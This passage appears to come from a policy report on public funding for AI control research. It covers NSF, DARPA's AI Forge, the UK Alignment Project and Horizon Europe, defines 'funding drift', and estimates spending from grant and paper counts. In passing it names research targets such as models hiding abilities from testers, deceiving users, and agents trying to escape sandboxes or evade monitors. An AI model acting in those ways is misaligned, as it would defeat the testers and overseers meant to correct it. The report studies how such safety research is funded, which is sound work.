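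The president's request is not binding either. For 2026 the White House asked to cut NSF's budget to about $3.9 billion, but Congress refused and appropriated about $8.8 billion. For 2027 the White House asked for about $4.0 billion, a cut of roughly 55% from the 2026 appropriation. The 2027 request is therefore poor evidence of what NSF will spend, though it does show what the White House wants.

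A budget request that Congress later rejects can still affect research. NSF has to plan its calls for proposals before it knows its budget, and a programme director who may have half as much money next year has reason to avoid new commitments. If Congress has not approved the year's spending by 1 October, when the US financial year begins, it usually passes a stopgap law that continues the previous year's spending and generally forbids agencies to start new activities. A new line of AI control research would have to wait under such a law.

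Even a large appropriation usually leaves the choice of research topics to the agency. Congress gives NSF most of its research money in one large account, and officials divide it among mathematics, biology, computer science and other fields. Committees sometimes use an accompanying report to tell an agency to support a particular subject. These reports usually lack the force of law, but agencies tend to follow them because the same committees decide their funding the following year. A legislator who wanted to protect control research could get a sentence into such a report more easily than a separate programme into law, but agency staff would then interpret the sentence, much as DARPA interpreted the one in the Action Plan.

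The White House gained more influence over the later steps in August 2025, when an executive order told agencies to have senior political appointees review new funding calls and discretionary grants. Expert reviewers still advise, but an appointee can reject a proposal they favoured if it does not fit the president's priorities. An appointee could in principle also use this power to keep a programme focused on its original purpose, if they noticed that a call for AI control research was mostly attracting proposals about network security.

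### Britain

The British process has fewer steps because the government normally controls Parliament. The Treasury sets each department's budget for several years at a time in a spending review, and can change the figures between reviews in budgets such as the one in October 2026. Parliament votes on the totals but almost never changes them. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology then divides its share among the bodies it funds, three of which matter most for AI risk research.

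AISI is part of the department. Ministers can change its priorities without passing a law, just as they changed its name in February 2025, and its own staff write the topic lists for its grants. This makes it the easiest of the three to direct toward a specific problem such as misaligned AI, or away from it if a new minister cares more about fraud or cyberattacks.

Ministers have less direct control over UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national funder of university research. They can set its budget and broad priorities, but under the Haldane principle, which a 2017 law spells out, researchers rather than politicians should judge individual proposals. Some of UKRI's calls for proposals name a theme, and others let applicants choose their own subject. These open calls can fund control research without anyone first deciding that it is a priority, but they don't guarantee it any money.

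The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which Parliament created in 2022, resembles DARPA but has no military mission. Each programme director chooses a problem and spends a budget on it. The law gives ministers little power over these choices, though they can issue directions on national security grounds. A change in political mood would therefore affect AISI first and ARIA last. This independence also leaves the public with few ways to correct ARIA if a programme director chooses badly.

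### The European Union

The EU chooses which research topics to fund before it invites proposals. Its member governments and the European Parliament agree on a seven-year budget and a law for the research programme, which for 2021 to 2027 is Horizon Europe. The European Commission then drafts work programmes, usually covering one to three years, that set out the results it expects from each call, the scope of the work and the money available. Committees of national officials have to approve these work programmes. Independent experts score the proposals for excellence, expected impact and quality of implementation, and the Commission or one of its agencies generally funds them in order of rank until the money runs out.

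Most of the argument about topics therefore takes place while the Commission is drafting the work programme. Governments comment on the drafts, as do associations of companies and research institutes that have formal partnerships with the Commission. A phrase such as "trustworthy AI" is easier to agree on than "misaligned AI", because a country whose researchers work on privacy or industrial robots can also expect to benefit from it. After the programme is adopted, reviewers can choose only among proposals that fit the text. If a new kind of AI failure is discovered a month later, the Commission has to amend the programme or wait for the next one.

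The European Research Council's governing body of scientists publishes calls with no set topics, and panels choose proposals on scientific quality alone. A researcher with a good idea about deceptive models can apply at the next deadline without first persuading the EU's 27 member governments that the subject is important.

### Review panels and programme managers

In NSF's merit review, a programme officer sends each proposal to outside scientists, who assess its intellectual merit and its wider benefits to society. The officer then recommends which proposals to fund, but can depart from the reviewers' ranking, for instance to support a younger researcher or a neglected topic. The officer has to justify any such choice.

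At DARPA, a programme manager starts with a goal and persuades the agency's leaders that it is worth pursuing. The manager then writes the call for proposals, has experts assess the submissions, and assembles a set of projects that together should reach the goal. Managers usually stay for only a few years. They can fund two rival methods at once and move money when one fails.

Suppose five reviewers mark two proposals out of 5. The first, to improve a known defence against malicious inputs, gets 4 from everyone. The second, to detect when a model is hiding its abilities, gets 5, 5, 5, 2 and 2, an average of 3.8. If there is money for only one and the panel goes by the average, it funds the first. A programme manager could read the comments, conclude that the two low marks came from people who had never worked on the problem, and fund the second instead. The manager could also be wrong, because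 the two sceptics might have been the only ones to spot a fatal flaw.

Panels favour work that several experts consider sound. This protects the public from one official's enthusiasms, and it works well in established subjects, where reviewers know which results to believe. In a small field such as control research, the funder may struggle to find reviewers who do not work with the applicants, and will look for others in machine learning or computer security. These reviewers can judge whether an experiment is well designed, but may be less able to judge whether it is relevant to a misaligned model. Reviewers also tend to mark down unfamiliar ideas.

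Programme managers favour work that serves the goal they have chosen. This helps control research if the goal is specific, because a manager can insist that every project treat the AI system as the adversary and reject even excellent proposals that do not. However, the outcome then depends on the manager's understanding of the problem and on the agency's mission. DARPA exists to serve national security, so a manager there has good reason to prefer a sandbox for a military agent to a general theory of how models acquire goals.

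AI Forge combines the two systems. Granted AI, a commercial blog about grants, describes it as a way around normal merit review, because the forum vets universities in advance and can then start projects quickly. It has a programme manager, Matthew Marge, but a council makes the selection, with NSF contributing its experience of merit review. NSF cited benefits to national security and to Americans in general as its reasons for taking part, and it joined through its technology directorate, whose mission is US competitiveness. Both agencies therefore have reasons to favour research that leads to a usable product.

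The demonstration at the end of the twelve months has the same effect. A monitor that catches an agent misbehaving or a sandbox that a skilled attacker cannot break makes a persuasive demonstration. A proof that some training method cannot rule out deception would be harder to show to officials, even if it mattered more. Such work would probably do better before a panel that includes theorists, or under a manager who has chosen theory as the goal, as happened with ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme and its search for mathematical safety guarantees.

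## What counts as funding drift

Funding drift occurs when money announced for one problem pays for research on another, and the funder has not announced a change of purpose. Suppose a science minister promises £10 million over three years for research on AI models that hide their abilities from testers, and most of it goes to laboratories that protect hospital networks from hackers. This is drift if the programme kept its original description and nobody announced a change. If the minister told parliament halfway through that hospitals had become more urgent, the government changed its priorities, and people can argue with that decision because they know about it.

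Drift makes the public record misleading, even when it is neither wasteful nor dishonest. The hospitals may have needed the money more, and everyone involved may have believed they were following the call. But a legislator who looks up the programme will think the state already pays for research on deceptive models, and will have less reason to vote for more of it.

A programme that ends as planned has not drifted. If all £10 million went to work on hidden abilities and the minister never promised a fourth year, there was no drift, even if the problem is still unsolved. Money also doesn't drift when the call was broad from the start. If the minister had promised £10 million for "trustworthy AI", a project on the privacy of hospital records would have been a legitimate use of it. Someone who wanted control research could object to the call's wording, but not to the award.

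It is often unclear whose announcement should be the standard for judging drift. A minister may have spoken of deceptive models while the agency's call for proposals used the term "trustworthy AI", and a charity that added money may have had its own purpose. The same grants can fit one of these purposes but not another, so anyone who alleges drift needs to say which purpose they mean.

### Four kinds of drift

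Relabelling starts with the applicants. A laboratory that has spent ten years stopping drones from colliding reads a call for proposals on loss of control over AI and describes its next drone project in those terms, without changing the work. Sometimes the new description is fair, because the work is relevant to loss of control.

Reviewers can cause drift even if every applicant is candid. Suppose 100 proposals are split evenly between hidden abilities and better-known kinds of robustness, and reviewers award ten grants, nine of them to the second group. Anyone who sees only the list of winners will conclude that hardly anybody wanted to study hidden abilities.

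The funder can also change what its terms mean, either between the announcement and the call or from one call to the next. DARPA's first list of challenges for AI Forge is a mild example, because it included tracing software components under AI control.

In the remaining kind of drift, a funder moves money elsewhere without changing its documents. For example, it might keep its alignment programme on its website but never open another funding round, and spend the next budget on cyber defence. This differs from a programme that ends on schedule, because the funder has led people to expect more funding or still calls alignment a priority.

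### How to detect it

One can detect drift by comparing the funder's stated purpose, the text of its call, the awards, and the researchers' published results. Noticing money that has moved also requires comparing one round's budget with the next.

| Compare | What a mismatch suggests | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose and call | The funder redefined its words | The purpose was vague to begin with |
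| Call and awards | Reviewers preferred familiar work | Few people proposed the intended work |
| Awards and published results | Applicants relabelled existing work | The research led somewhere unexpected |
| One round's budget and the next | The money moved elsewhere | The programme ended as planned |

Comparing the funding call with the awards is the easiest step, but without the rejected proposals, which funders rarely publish, it can't separate the reviewers' preferences from the applicants'. Showing relabelling also requires the team's papers from before the grant. Relabelling is likely if the papers from before and after the grant address the same problem and only the grant abstract mentions a different one.

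If a funder promised work on the control problem, its awards can be sorted by the adversary test, which is whether a project would still help if the AI system itself were the adversary. One off-topic grant in sixty does not amount to drift. Where award amounts are public, the amount of money is a better measure of drift than the number of projects.

### Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

In February 2023, NSF opened a programme with two philanthropic funders that work closely together, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and the foundation Good Ventures. They planned to spend $20 million over two financial years. NSF's call, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), sought foundational research leading to systems "in which safety is ensured with high levels of confidence". A learning-enabled system is any system with a machine-learning component, such as a car that recognises pedestrians.

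Open Philanthropy gave $5 million and described the aim in similar terms, as finding ways to guarantee the safety of machine learning systems. But it made the grant as part of its work on potential risks from advanced AI, a narrower concern than the safety of every car and hospital device that uses machine learning.

Part of the call covered the control problem. NSF's examples of undesirable behaviour included "competently achieving unintended objectives", and it invited methods for inspecting a model's internal logic to find behaviour that ordinary tests miss. It also invited work on extreme events, unfamiliar conditions and human error, in fields from medicine to finance. *$20 Million in NSF Grants for Safety Research*, an announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, said that the request was broad and that this is common for NSF. NSF ruled out few subjects, including computer security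 research on "securing learning-enabled systems against adversaries".

The conditions for applicants probably narrowed the field more than the list of topics did. Every team had to define safety precisely for the whole system, state what it assumed about the environment, and explain how it would validate its guarantees. The smaller grants offered up to $800,000 over at most three years. The larger ones offered up to $1.5 million over four years, but also required teams to experiment on an actual system. Teams can meet these conditions much more easily when they are trying to keep a drone from hitting the ceiling than when they are trying to keep a language model from deceiving people.

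NSF announced $10.9 million for the first 11 projects, slightly more than the $10 million and nine projects it had planned for the round. The table sorts the 11 projects by the adversary test. NSF described each project in only a few lines, so the sorting is rough.

| Universities | What the team set out to do | Control research? |
|---|---|---|
| Harvard | Give mathematical assurances that generative AI will not stray from its intended behaviour | Yes |
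| UCLA, Illinois | Check and enforce safety limits on what AI programs generate, and align them with human values | Partly |
| Princeton | Build a supervisor that watches robots and intervenes when necessary | No, but the monitor might carry over |
| Michigan, Arizona State, Ohio State | Add safety guarantees to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards | Probably not |
| Pennsylvania | Add mathematical safety constraints to reinforcement learning | Probably not |
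| Wisconsin–Madison | Detect data unlike anything the system saw in training | No |
| Virginia Tech, Berkeley | Keep power systems safe in rare events | No |
| Illinois, South Carolina | Help autonomous systems adapt to unknown obstacles | No |
| Pennsylvania, Berkeley | Balance safety against the need to gather data in unknown environments | No |
| Virginia | Stress-test driverless-car software in rare traffic situations | No |
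| Nebraska, Augusta | Assess the safety of autonomous systems in uncertain environments | No |

One project is clearly control research and another is partly so. A generous reader could count five of the 11 by adding the Princeton monitor and the two reinforcement-learning projects, because a system that learns from rewards can learn the wrong goal. The rest deal with failures that have no adversary. Augusta University's *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems*, for example, lists collisions with vehicles, bicycles and pedestrians as the hazards to avoid. The word "adversarial" in the Virginia project's title refers to test scenarios that the researchers generate themselves.

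None of the 11 is computer security. The engineering of robots, vehicles and other physical machines gained more than any other neighbouring field. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), from a meeting that Rajeev Alur of the University of Pennsylvania organised, confirms that most of the programme's investigators came from control theory, cyber-physical systems or formal methods. Control theory is the mathematics of steering physical systems, such as keeping an aircraft level in gusty wind, and despite its name it is not about the AI control problem.

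### The second round and the workshop

The second deadline was in January 2024, and the awards from that round are scattered across university pages and grant listings. Four awards with dates that fit the round give some idea of what it funded.

Some funded projects involve no adversary. Purdue University received a grant to test and repair driverless-car software in near-collision traffic, according to *Whitebox Testing, Debugging, and Repairing for Multi-module Autonomous Vehicles*, a CPS-VO listing for researchers on cyber-physical systems. The University of New Hampshire's *Learning Safe Policy from Human Demonstrations to Support Robot-Assisted Aging-in-Place* lists a grant of $1,499,417, just below the cap, for robots that help older people stay in their homes.

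The third award is closer to control research. Adams (2024), in *Improving the safety of LLM foundation models*, reports that two professors at Illinois received $800,000 to monitor, improve and certify foundation models, the large models that developers adapt for many uses. Whether their work would help against a model trying to evade its monitors depends on their methods.

The fourth went to a team at Georgia Tech that combines two approaches to machine learning. The abstract in CPS-VO's *Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches* repeats several of NSF's sentences almost word for word, including the remark that engineers usually evaluate systems "pointwise with respect to a fixed test set". This raises the question of relabelling, but applicants often echo a call to show that they have read it. The lead researcher already worked on safe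 autonomy, which was well within the programme's scope, so he had little need to disguise anything. Copied wording is therefore only a reason to check a team's earlier papers.

The investigators met in Philadelphia in February 2025. The host, the ASSET Center, said in its notice, *NSF Workshop on the Science of Safe AI*, that the discussions were meant "to broaden the scope" of the programme. One of the four working groups took up attacks and defences, including prompt injection, poisoned training data and model theft. NSF had excluded this kind of work two years earlier.

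The workshop also changed how people described some of the research. NSF had invited interpretability research as a way to find unexpected behaviour in a model, but the *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* presents it largely as a way to defend models against attacks. The report divides safety into safety with respect to the system's state, to adversaries, and to the people who deal with the system. It has no separate category for a system that works against its own operators. A funder that built its next programme on these categories could easily end up redefining "safe AI" as protection from attackers. However, the report does not commit NSF to anything, and the participants published their proposals openly.

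### Did the NSF programme drift?

All 11 first-round projects fit NSF's call, which was broad from the start, so they are not evidence of drift. NSF planned two deadlines, held both and has since archived the call, so the programme appears to have ended on schedule.

The result is worse when measured against Open Philanthropy's concern with advanced AI, since much of the money went to cars, robots and power grids. But Open Philanthropy had endorsed the wording of the call and agreed that NSF alone would choose the winners. Its staff could see the proposals and observe the review, but could not vote. The focus on advanced AI was diluted openly, while the partners were drafting the call.

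Reviewers may also have preferred familiar work. That would explain the mix of investigators, but so would the strict conditions, if they attracted mainly applicants who prove things about machines. NSF could distinguish between these explanations by looking at the proposals it declined.

The comparison with published results will take longer. NSF requires a public summary of outcomes within 120 days of each grant's end. The Purdue and Georgia Tech grants run until the end of September 2027, so their summaries are due by late January 2028. Papers published earlier can give an early indication, particularly for the Harvard project, where it matters most whether the theory applies to a system that is trying to get around its safeguards.

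### The Alignment Project

AISI launched the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 with just over £15 million from a coalition of governments, companies and philanthropies. According to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, the fund was to cover alignment, control and interpretability. The call for proposals closely matched the fund's stated purpose, and its wording excluded ordinary network-security projects.

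UK AISI's call defined the problem narrowly but left the method open, roughly the reverse of NSF's. It arranged topics by academic discipline so that economists or cognitive scientists could find questions suited to them, and it accepted ideas from outside the list if they addressed the same problem. This makes it easier to recruit people from other fields, but it also makes it easy to relabel existing work, because an applicant can keep almost any method and add a paragraph on alignment.

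The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) received over 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. AISI shortlisted 101 of them after checking their relevance, feasibility and other qualities. It then helped the applicants sharpen their plans, including the argument for how the research would reduce the risk, before expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals. The process was fast, as applicants had six weeks to apply and were due to hear the outcome of the first stage within a week of the deadline, according to AISI's *How to apply*.

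In February 2026 AISI announced 60 grants, fewer than one for every 13 applications. New backers had brought the fund to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, whose models the research concerns. The fund averages £450,000 per project, and grants range from £50,000 to £1 million.

AISI described three of the projects to illustrate the range of the portfolio, so they are not a random sample. The project from LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is plainly alignment research. LawZero is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning, and LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, to reduce the risk of deception or hidden agendas.

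Economists at Yale and MIT are studying how rules and incentives could shape the behaviour of AI systems. Part of their work concerns memory, since designers can deliberately make an AI system forget things, which they cannot do with a human employee. Designing rules for an agent whose aims may differ from the designer's is a standard problem in economics, and it applies well to a misaligned model.

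The Stanford project is the hardest of the three to classify. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are working on an optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's numbers during training, which Silverstein and a colleague had already developed. It follows a known probability distribution, so engineers may be able to predict what kind of model the training will produce. The team will test whether the method speeds up training, improves performance and can steer training away from misaligned solutions. The grant will have paid for alignment research if the eventual papers show that the steering works, but for general AI research if they report only faster training.

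On this evidence the first round did not drift, although the published results could still change that.

### The round that did not open

In February 2026, the UK government promised in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* that a second round of the Alignment Project would open that summer. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) repeated the date on its website in March. By 13 August, AISI's page *The Alignment Project* said that applications were closed and that AISI was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to offer other academic grants.

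The notice gave no reason. The people who would have run the round may already have left. *Import AI 461* (Clark, 2026) reported in June that researchers from AISI's Alignment team, whose support AISI had offered to grantees, had helped found Sequent, a nonprofit for research on aligning superintelligent systems. The money may also have run out, since the first round used the whole £27 million and a second would have needed new pledges. Both explanations could be true, but nothing AISI has published confirms either.

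There was no obvious successor either. At the end of May, the UK AI Security Institute's *Grants* listed two other schemes, both older than the Alignment Project. The Challenge Fund offers up to £200,000 per project in fields such as cyber-attacks and AI misuse. The Systemic Safety Grants, which had stopped taking applications, support work on AI in infrastructure such as hospitals and energy grids.

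In October the UK government announced a large package of AI spending. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* lists £130 million for two cyber-defence programmes, £165 million for biosecurity, and £120 million for AISI to spend on testing, research and technical standards. The article mentions no grants for alignment, though AISI could fund some as research. It also does not suggest that the cyber-defence money came out of an alignment budget.

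The fourth kind of drift, in which the money moves elsewhere, is possible here but unproven. The government said more alignment grants were coming and they did not come, so the programme did not simply end on schedule. This would become drift if the academic grants AISI expects to offer funded research on cyber-attacks and misuse while AISI still called alignment a priority. If they funded research on misaligned systems under another name, the missing round would have been only a delay.

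## How much public money reaches control research

Neither the US nor the UK government reports its spending on control research as a separate sum. Estimates have to come from grant databases, agency budgets or published papers, most of which have no category for control research. The best-documented count of grants covers NSF and stops in September 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out.

### Five hundred abstracts

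The Federation of American Scientists searched NSF's public list of awards for grants from the computing directorate, the agency's main funder of AI research. The search terms were "artificial intelligence", "machine learning", "natural language processing", "reinforcement learning", their abbreviations, and "computer vision". The search returned about 1,000 grants for each financial year from 2018 to 2022. The analysts accepted many results that had little to do with AI because they wanted to miss as little as possible, but the search would probably still have missed abstracts that mentioned only "deep learning" or "neural networks".

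They drew 100 grants at random from each year, read the titles and abstracts, and assigned each grant a main purpose and sometimes a second or third. Four purposes counted as trustworthy AI. The others were capabilities (making AI systems better at their tasks), applications (using existing methods to study, say, rainfall) and "other", for grants that were not about AI, which they left out of the count.

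| Main purpose | Share of AI grant money | Change from 2018 to 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness/safety | About 6% | No clear trend |
| Interpretability | About 2% | No substantial growth |
| Fairness | About 2% | No clear trend |
| Privacy | From under 1% to 5% or 6% | Steep rise, starting around 2020 |
| All four together | 10–15% | No clear trend |

The study's privacy figures differ slightly between its summary, where they rise from 0.1% to about 5%, and its main text, where they rise from under 1% to over 6%. Including grants with trustworthy AI as a second or third purpose brings the total for the five years to roughly 18%.

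None of the categories is specific to control research. A project on deceptive models could fall under robustness/safety or interpretability, depending on its method, or even under capabilities, since a system that learns what people want from it also performs its tasks better. The 6% for robustness/safety is therefore neither an estimate of control research nor a strict upper limit on it.

The study estimates that NSF spent nearly $800 million a year on AI research, of which about $20 million went to programmes dedicated to trustworthy AI. If the shares found in the computing directorate held across all of NSF's AI spending, trustworthy AI received $80 million to $120 million a year, most of it through ordinary grants. Counting only named programmes, such as Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, would miss most of this money. On the same assumption, robustness and interpretability together would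 have received about $64 million a year.

### What a sample of 100 can show

A share of 2% in a sample of 100 means two grants, if all grants are the same size. With different random numbers the sample might easily have contained none, or five. Statisticians express this uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval from L to U, where

P(X ≥ 2 | L) = 0.025 and P(X ≤ 2 | U) = 0.025

and X is the number of such grants in the sample. L is the true share at which two or more would turn up only 2.5% of the time, and U the share at which two or fewer would. Solving the equations gives about 0.2% for L and 7% for U. Two interpretability grants in the sample would fit a true share of 0.5%, and they would also fit one of 6%.

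The real samples were smaller than 100 because, after drawing them, the analysts removed the grants that were not about AI. If they had removed half and one of the remaining 50 was about interpretability, the interval would run from 0.05% to almost 11%.

If NSF had doubled a topic's true share of grants from 2% to 4% between two years, samples of 100 grants from each year would have about a one in four chance of showing no increase. The count would have to rise from two grants to ten to be statistically significant under Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts. The study's finding of no growth in interpretability can therefore rule out an enormous increase but not a doubling. Even the steep rise in privacy would narrowly miss statistical significance if it came from one grant in the first year and six in the last.

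Estimates of the share of money are less certain than estimates of the share of grants, because one large award can skew a sample. In a sample of 99 grants of $500,000 each and one research centre at $5 million, the centre would account for 9% of the money.

The five-year averages are more reliable. Ten grants in a pooled sample of 500 give an interval of about 1% to 3.7%, which is narrow enough to conclude that interpretability was a small part of NSF's AI funding. The federation asks readers to treat its numbers with caution, mainly because sorting the abstracts took so much personal judgement.

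### Counting organisations

AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) used an older way to measure the field, adding up the budgets of organisations that explicitly worked to reduce existential risk (human extinction or a comparably final disaster) from superintelligent machines. These organisations spent $1.75 million in 2014, $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016, with a loose forecast of $10.5 million for 2017.

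These sums date from when the field was much smaller, but the method is still instructive. The total includes non-technical work such as strategy, outreach and training in rational thinking, as well as company researchers at a guessed cost of $300,000 each. It leaves out anyone in mainstream computer science who worked on verification, auditing or transparency for other reasons. A professor with an NSF grant to prove that a robot stays within its instructions would not have been counted, however useful the proof.

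The count showed that the field had almost quadrupled in two years. It provided almost no information about government funding, because most of the money seems to have been private and AI Impacts did not list public funds separately. The low total is therefore weak evidence that the state was neglecting the control problem, although it does show how few people worked mainly on it.

### Counting papers

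Papers are easier to count than grants because they are public. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, trained a program to recognise articles on AI safety. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 such articles from 2018 to 2023. The yearly number rose by 312% over that period, but safety still made up only about 2% of AI research because the rest of the field grew too. A newer table in ETO's *AI safety*, covering 2019 to 2024, lists 11,829 articles with American authors, 6,772 with Chinese authors and 2,471 with British authors. The American articles are 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 worldwide.

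ETO's *How we define AI safety* deliberately defines the field broadly, as research on getting AI systems to do their intended jobs with few harmful side effects in real use. This includes alignment, but also driverless cars in bad weather and bias in loan decisions. It excludes most research on privacy, which the federation counted as trustworthy AI and which had become the largest of its four categories by 2022. The program also makes mistakes. It learned from rules that ETO accepted if at least 74% of the articles each one picked out in a trial belonged.

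*How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a 2026 count on the online forum LessWrong, used a narrower definition and a narrower pool. A language model used titles and abstracts to classify all 55,794 papers that three leading machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) had accepted since 2019. It put general reliability, explainability and fairness in separate classes, and counted 2,328 papers as AI safety. These rose from nine in 2019, or 0.3% of the papers accepted that year, to 999 in 2026, or 8.3%, not yet including NeurIPS.

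The count splits these papers into 17 topics, which fall roughly into four groups by the adversary the work has in mind.

| Topics | Papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| The system itself: alignment training, scalable oversight (supervising work that people cannot easily check), monitoring, deception, theory of agents, AI control, model organisms | 749 | 32% |
| Interpretability | 657 | 28% |
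| Mostly outsiders: adversarial robustness, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), safeguards | 783 | 34% |
| Everything else, such as tests for dangerous capabilities | 139 | 6% |

On this grouping, control research made up about a third of the safety papers, or up to 60% if all the interpretability work is included. Even the lower figure may be too high, because much alignment training simply makes chatbots more helpful. Only nine papers in eight years were about AI control in the narrow sense, though conference proceedings undercount this work because much safety research appears in workshops, reports and blog posts.

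The field has grown enough that older descriptions of it as tiny are out of date, but this does not show that governments paid for the growth. About 600 of the safety papers counted had links to a list of specialist organisations and funders. Open Philanthropy was linked to 120, far more than any other philanthropy. In 2026, only 150 of the 954 safety papers with available texts had such a link. Some of the other 804 presumably had public grants, while companies or the universities themselves paid for others, but the published figures do not separate these sources.

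Paper counts are also a poor measure of spending. A theorist and a doctoral student can write a paper with little equipment, while an experiment on large models may need a great deal of computing power. If such experiments are more common in one topic than another, the topics' shares of papers will differ from their shares of spending.

### The same ten grants, counted four ways

Much of the disagreement between these counts comes from their definitions. Suppose an agency awards the ten invented grants below, worth $10 million in total. The first method, used by AI Impacts, counts grants to recipients that call themselves AI safety organisations. The second counts grants with a stated aim of dealing with AI systems that work against their operators. The third is the adversary test, which also includes some defences against outsiders. The last column uses the federation's four kinds of trustworthy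 AI.

| Grant | $ million | Safety organisation | Stated aim | Adversary test | Trustworthy AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect models that fail safety tests on purpose | 0.5 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Train models not to deceive their users | 0.5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Build a sandbox for agents that may try to escape | 1.0 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Limit data leaving a data centre, to stop spies | 1.5 | No | No | Yes | No |
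| Map how a language model stores concepts | 1.0 | No | No | Perhaps | Yes |
| Recognise doctored photographs | 1.0 | No | No | No | Yes |
| Keep driverless cars safe in snow | 1.5 | No | No | No | Yes |
| Make loan scores fair to ethnic groups | 0.8 | No | No | No | Yes |
| Protect patients' records in training data | 1.2 | No | No | No | Yes |
| Filter phishing emails | 1.0 | No | No | No | No |
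| **Total counted** | **10.0** | **0.5** | **2.0** | **3.5–4.5** | **7.5** |

Depending on how it is counted, control research receives 5%, 20%, or 35% to 45% of the money. The highest figure is nine times the lowest, though the grants are the same. A minister who announced $7.5 million for trustworthy AI and a critic who replied that AI safety organisations had received $500,000 would both be telling the truth.

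The control share also depends on whether we count projects or dollars. Three of the ten grants have the stated aim, which is 30% of the grants, but they receive 20% of the money. This difference would matter in practice if control projects were usually smaller than projects that need vehicles or laboratories.

The stated aim seems the best measure of what the agency meant to fund. The adversary test is better for judging what might help, but it includes a project that the agency may not have realised was control research. In this example, the data-centre grant alone raises the control share from 20% to 35%, and a later official could cancel it as an ordinary security project without anyone in the alignment field objecting.

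### The two institutes

Press coverage usually measures public effort by the budgets of the two government institutes, partly because these are easy to find. DSIT (2025), the British science department, planned £66 million for AISI in the 2025/26 financial year and £60 million in each of the next four. Newspapers sometimes report the £66 million beside a figure of £240 million, as Mint did, but the larger figure is the total for the four later years, not an extra grant. DSIT described the money as enough to maintain current operations. The £120 million for AISI in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) is in addition to this funding.

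The American centre, now called CAISSI, has up to $10 million a year. Congress gave its parent body, NIST, $1.85 billion for 2026. The committees' accompanying instructions, as quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in Commerce Justice and Science bill*, require "no less than" $55 million for AI research and measurement, but allow "up to" $10 million for the centre. NIST could therefore spend less than $10 million on the centre without defying the committees.

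The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation joined universities, companies and other groups in asking House appropriators to raise these sums for 2027 (ARI, 2026). Congress was still negotiating that year's spending in late November, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. The stopgap law then in force was due to expire on 11 December.

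Neither budget is specifically for control research. The AI Security Institute describes its work as testing leading AI systems, informing policymakers, and researching solutions. A test can reveal that a model conceals its abilities, but the developer still needs a method to stop the model from doing so.

Some work on testing is itself control research, such as working out how to test a model that recognises tests. But many tests have nothing to do with the control problem, such as those that measure how much a chatbot could help a criminal make a weapon. AISI's research into solutions likewise includes safeguards against misuse as well as alignment and AI control. DSIT's spending table has a single line for the institute, so an outsider cannot tell how much goes to each kind of work.

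The institutes may not be the largest public source of money for control research. UK Research and Innovation was due to receive £9.2 billion in 2026/27, more than 150 times AISI's planned £60 million. If 1% of that went to control research, it would exceed AISI's whole planned budget. The true share is probably far below 1%, because the £9.2 billion pays for every subject from medicine to history, but none of the counts of grants or papers shows what it is.

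### How wide the range is

From 2018 to 2022, NSF spent 8% of its AI research money, or $64 million a year, on robustness and interpretability. That is a reasonable starting point for estimating its spending on control research, although only part of it can have qualified. Of the first 11 projects in NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program, one was clearly control research, and five could count under a generous reading. If the same proportions held for the $64 million, NSF spent about $6 million to $29 million a year on control research, or 0.7% to 3.6% of its AI research money.

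That calculation may overstate funding for the earlier years, since it uses proportions from a later programme that was specifically about safety. Only 1% of the conference papers accepted in 2022 were about AI safety in the narrow sense, and control research was some fraction of those, which suggests a lower figure. A few million dollars a year seems more likely than $29 million, though the evidence cannot rule out either.

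The share has probably risen since. If the 2026 safety papers had the same mix of topics as those of the whole period, control research made up about 3% of all accepted papers, or 5% including interpretability. Estimating public spending from these figures would require assuming that government funding kept pace with funding from companies and philanthropies, which nobody has shown.

In Britain, AISI's annual budget caps what the institute can spend on control research, apart from outside contributions and the October money. The Alignment Project is the clearest addition, but its £27 million was a single round of mixed public and private funds. In the United States, CAISI could have spent at most $10 million from its own allocation in 2026, and AI Forge had yet to announce any awards. These figures cover only programmes with AI safety or control in their remit, so they leave out work such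 as a mathematician's research on deceptive models under an ordinary university grant.

The most useful missing data would come from repeating the federation's exercise for the years after 2022, with control research as its own category and several people sorting each abstract independently. The sample would need to be far larger than 100 grants a year. If the true share is 2%, a 95% interval of about one percentage point either side requires roughly 750 AI grants, which may be close to all that the directorate awards in a year. NSF could do this sorting better than outsiders because it holds the full proposals, which may state aims that the abstracts leave out.

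To show how much public money reaches control research, AISI and CAISSI would have to publish how they divide their money between testing, misuse and control research. That would be a change of direction for CAISSI, which has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

It would be easier to check the safety papers' acknowledgements, where researchers often name their funders. Someone could search the papers for NSF, UK Research and Innovation and the European Union, as was done for philanthropies in the LessWrong count. This would show which public funders supported published control research, but not how much they paid, and it would miss classified work.

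## Why computer security attracts public money

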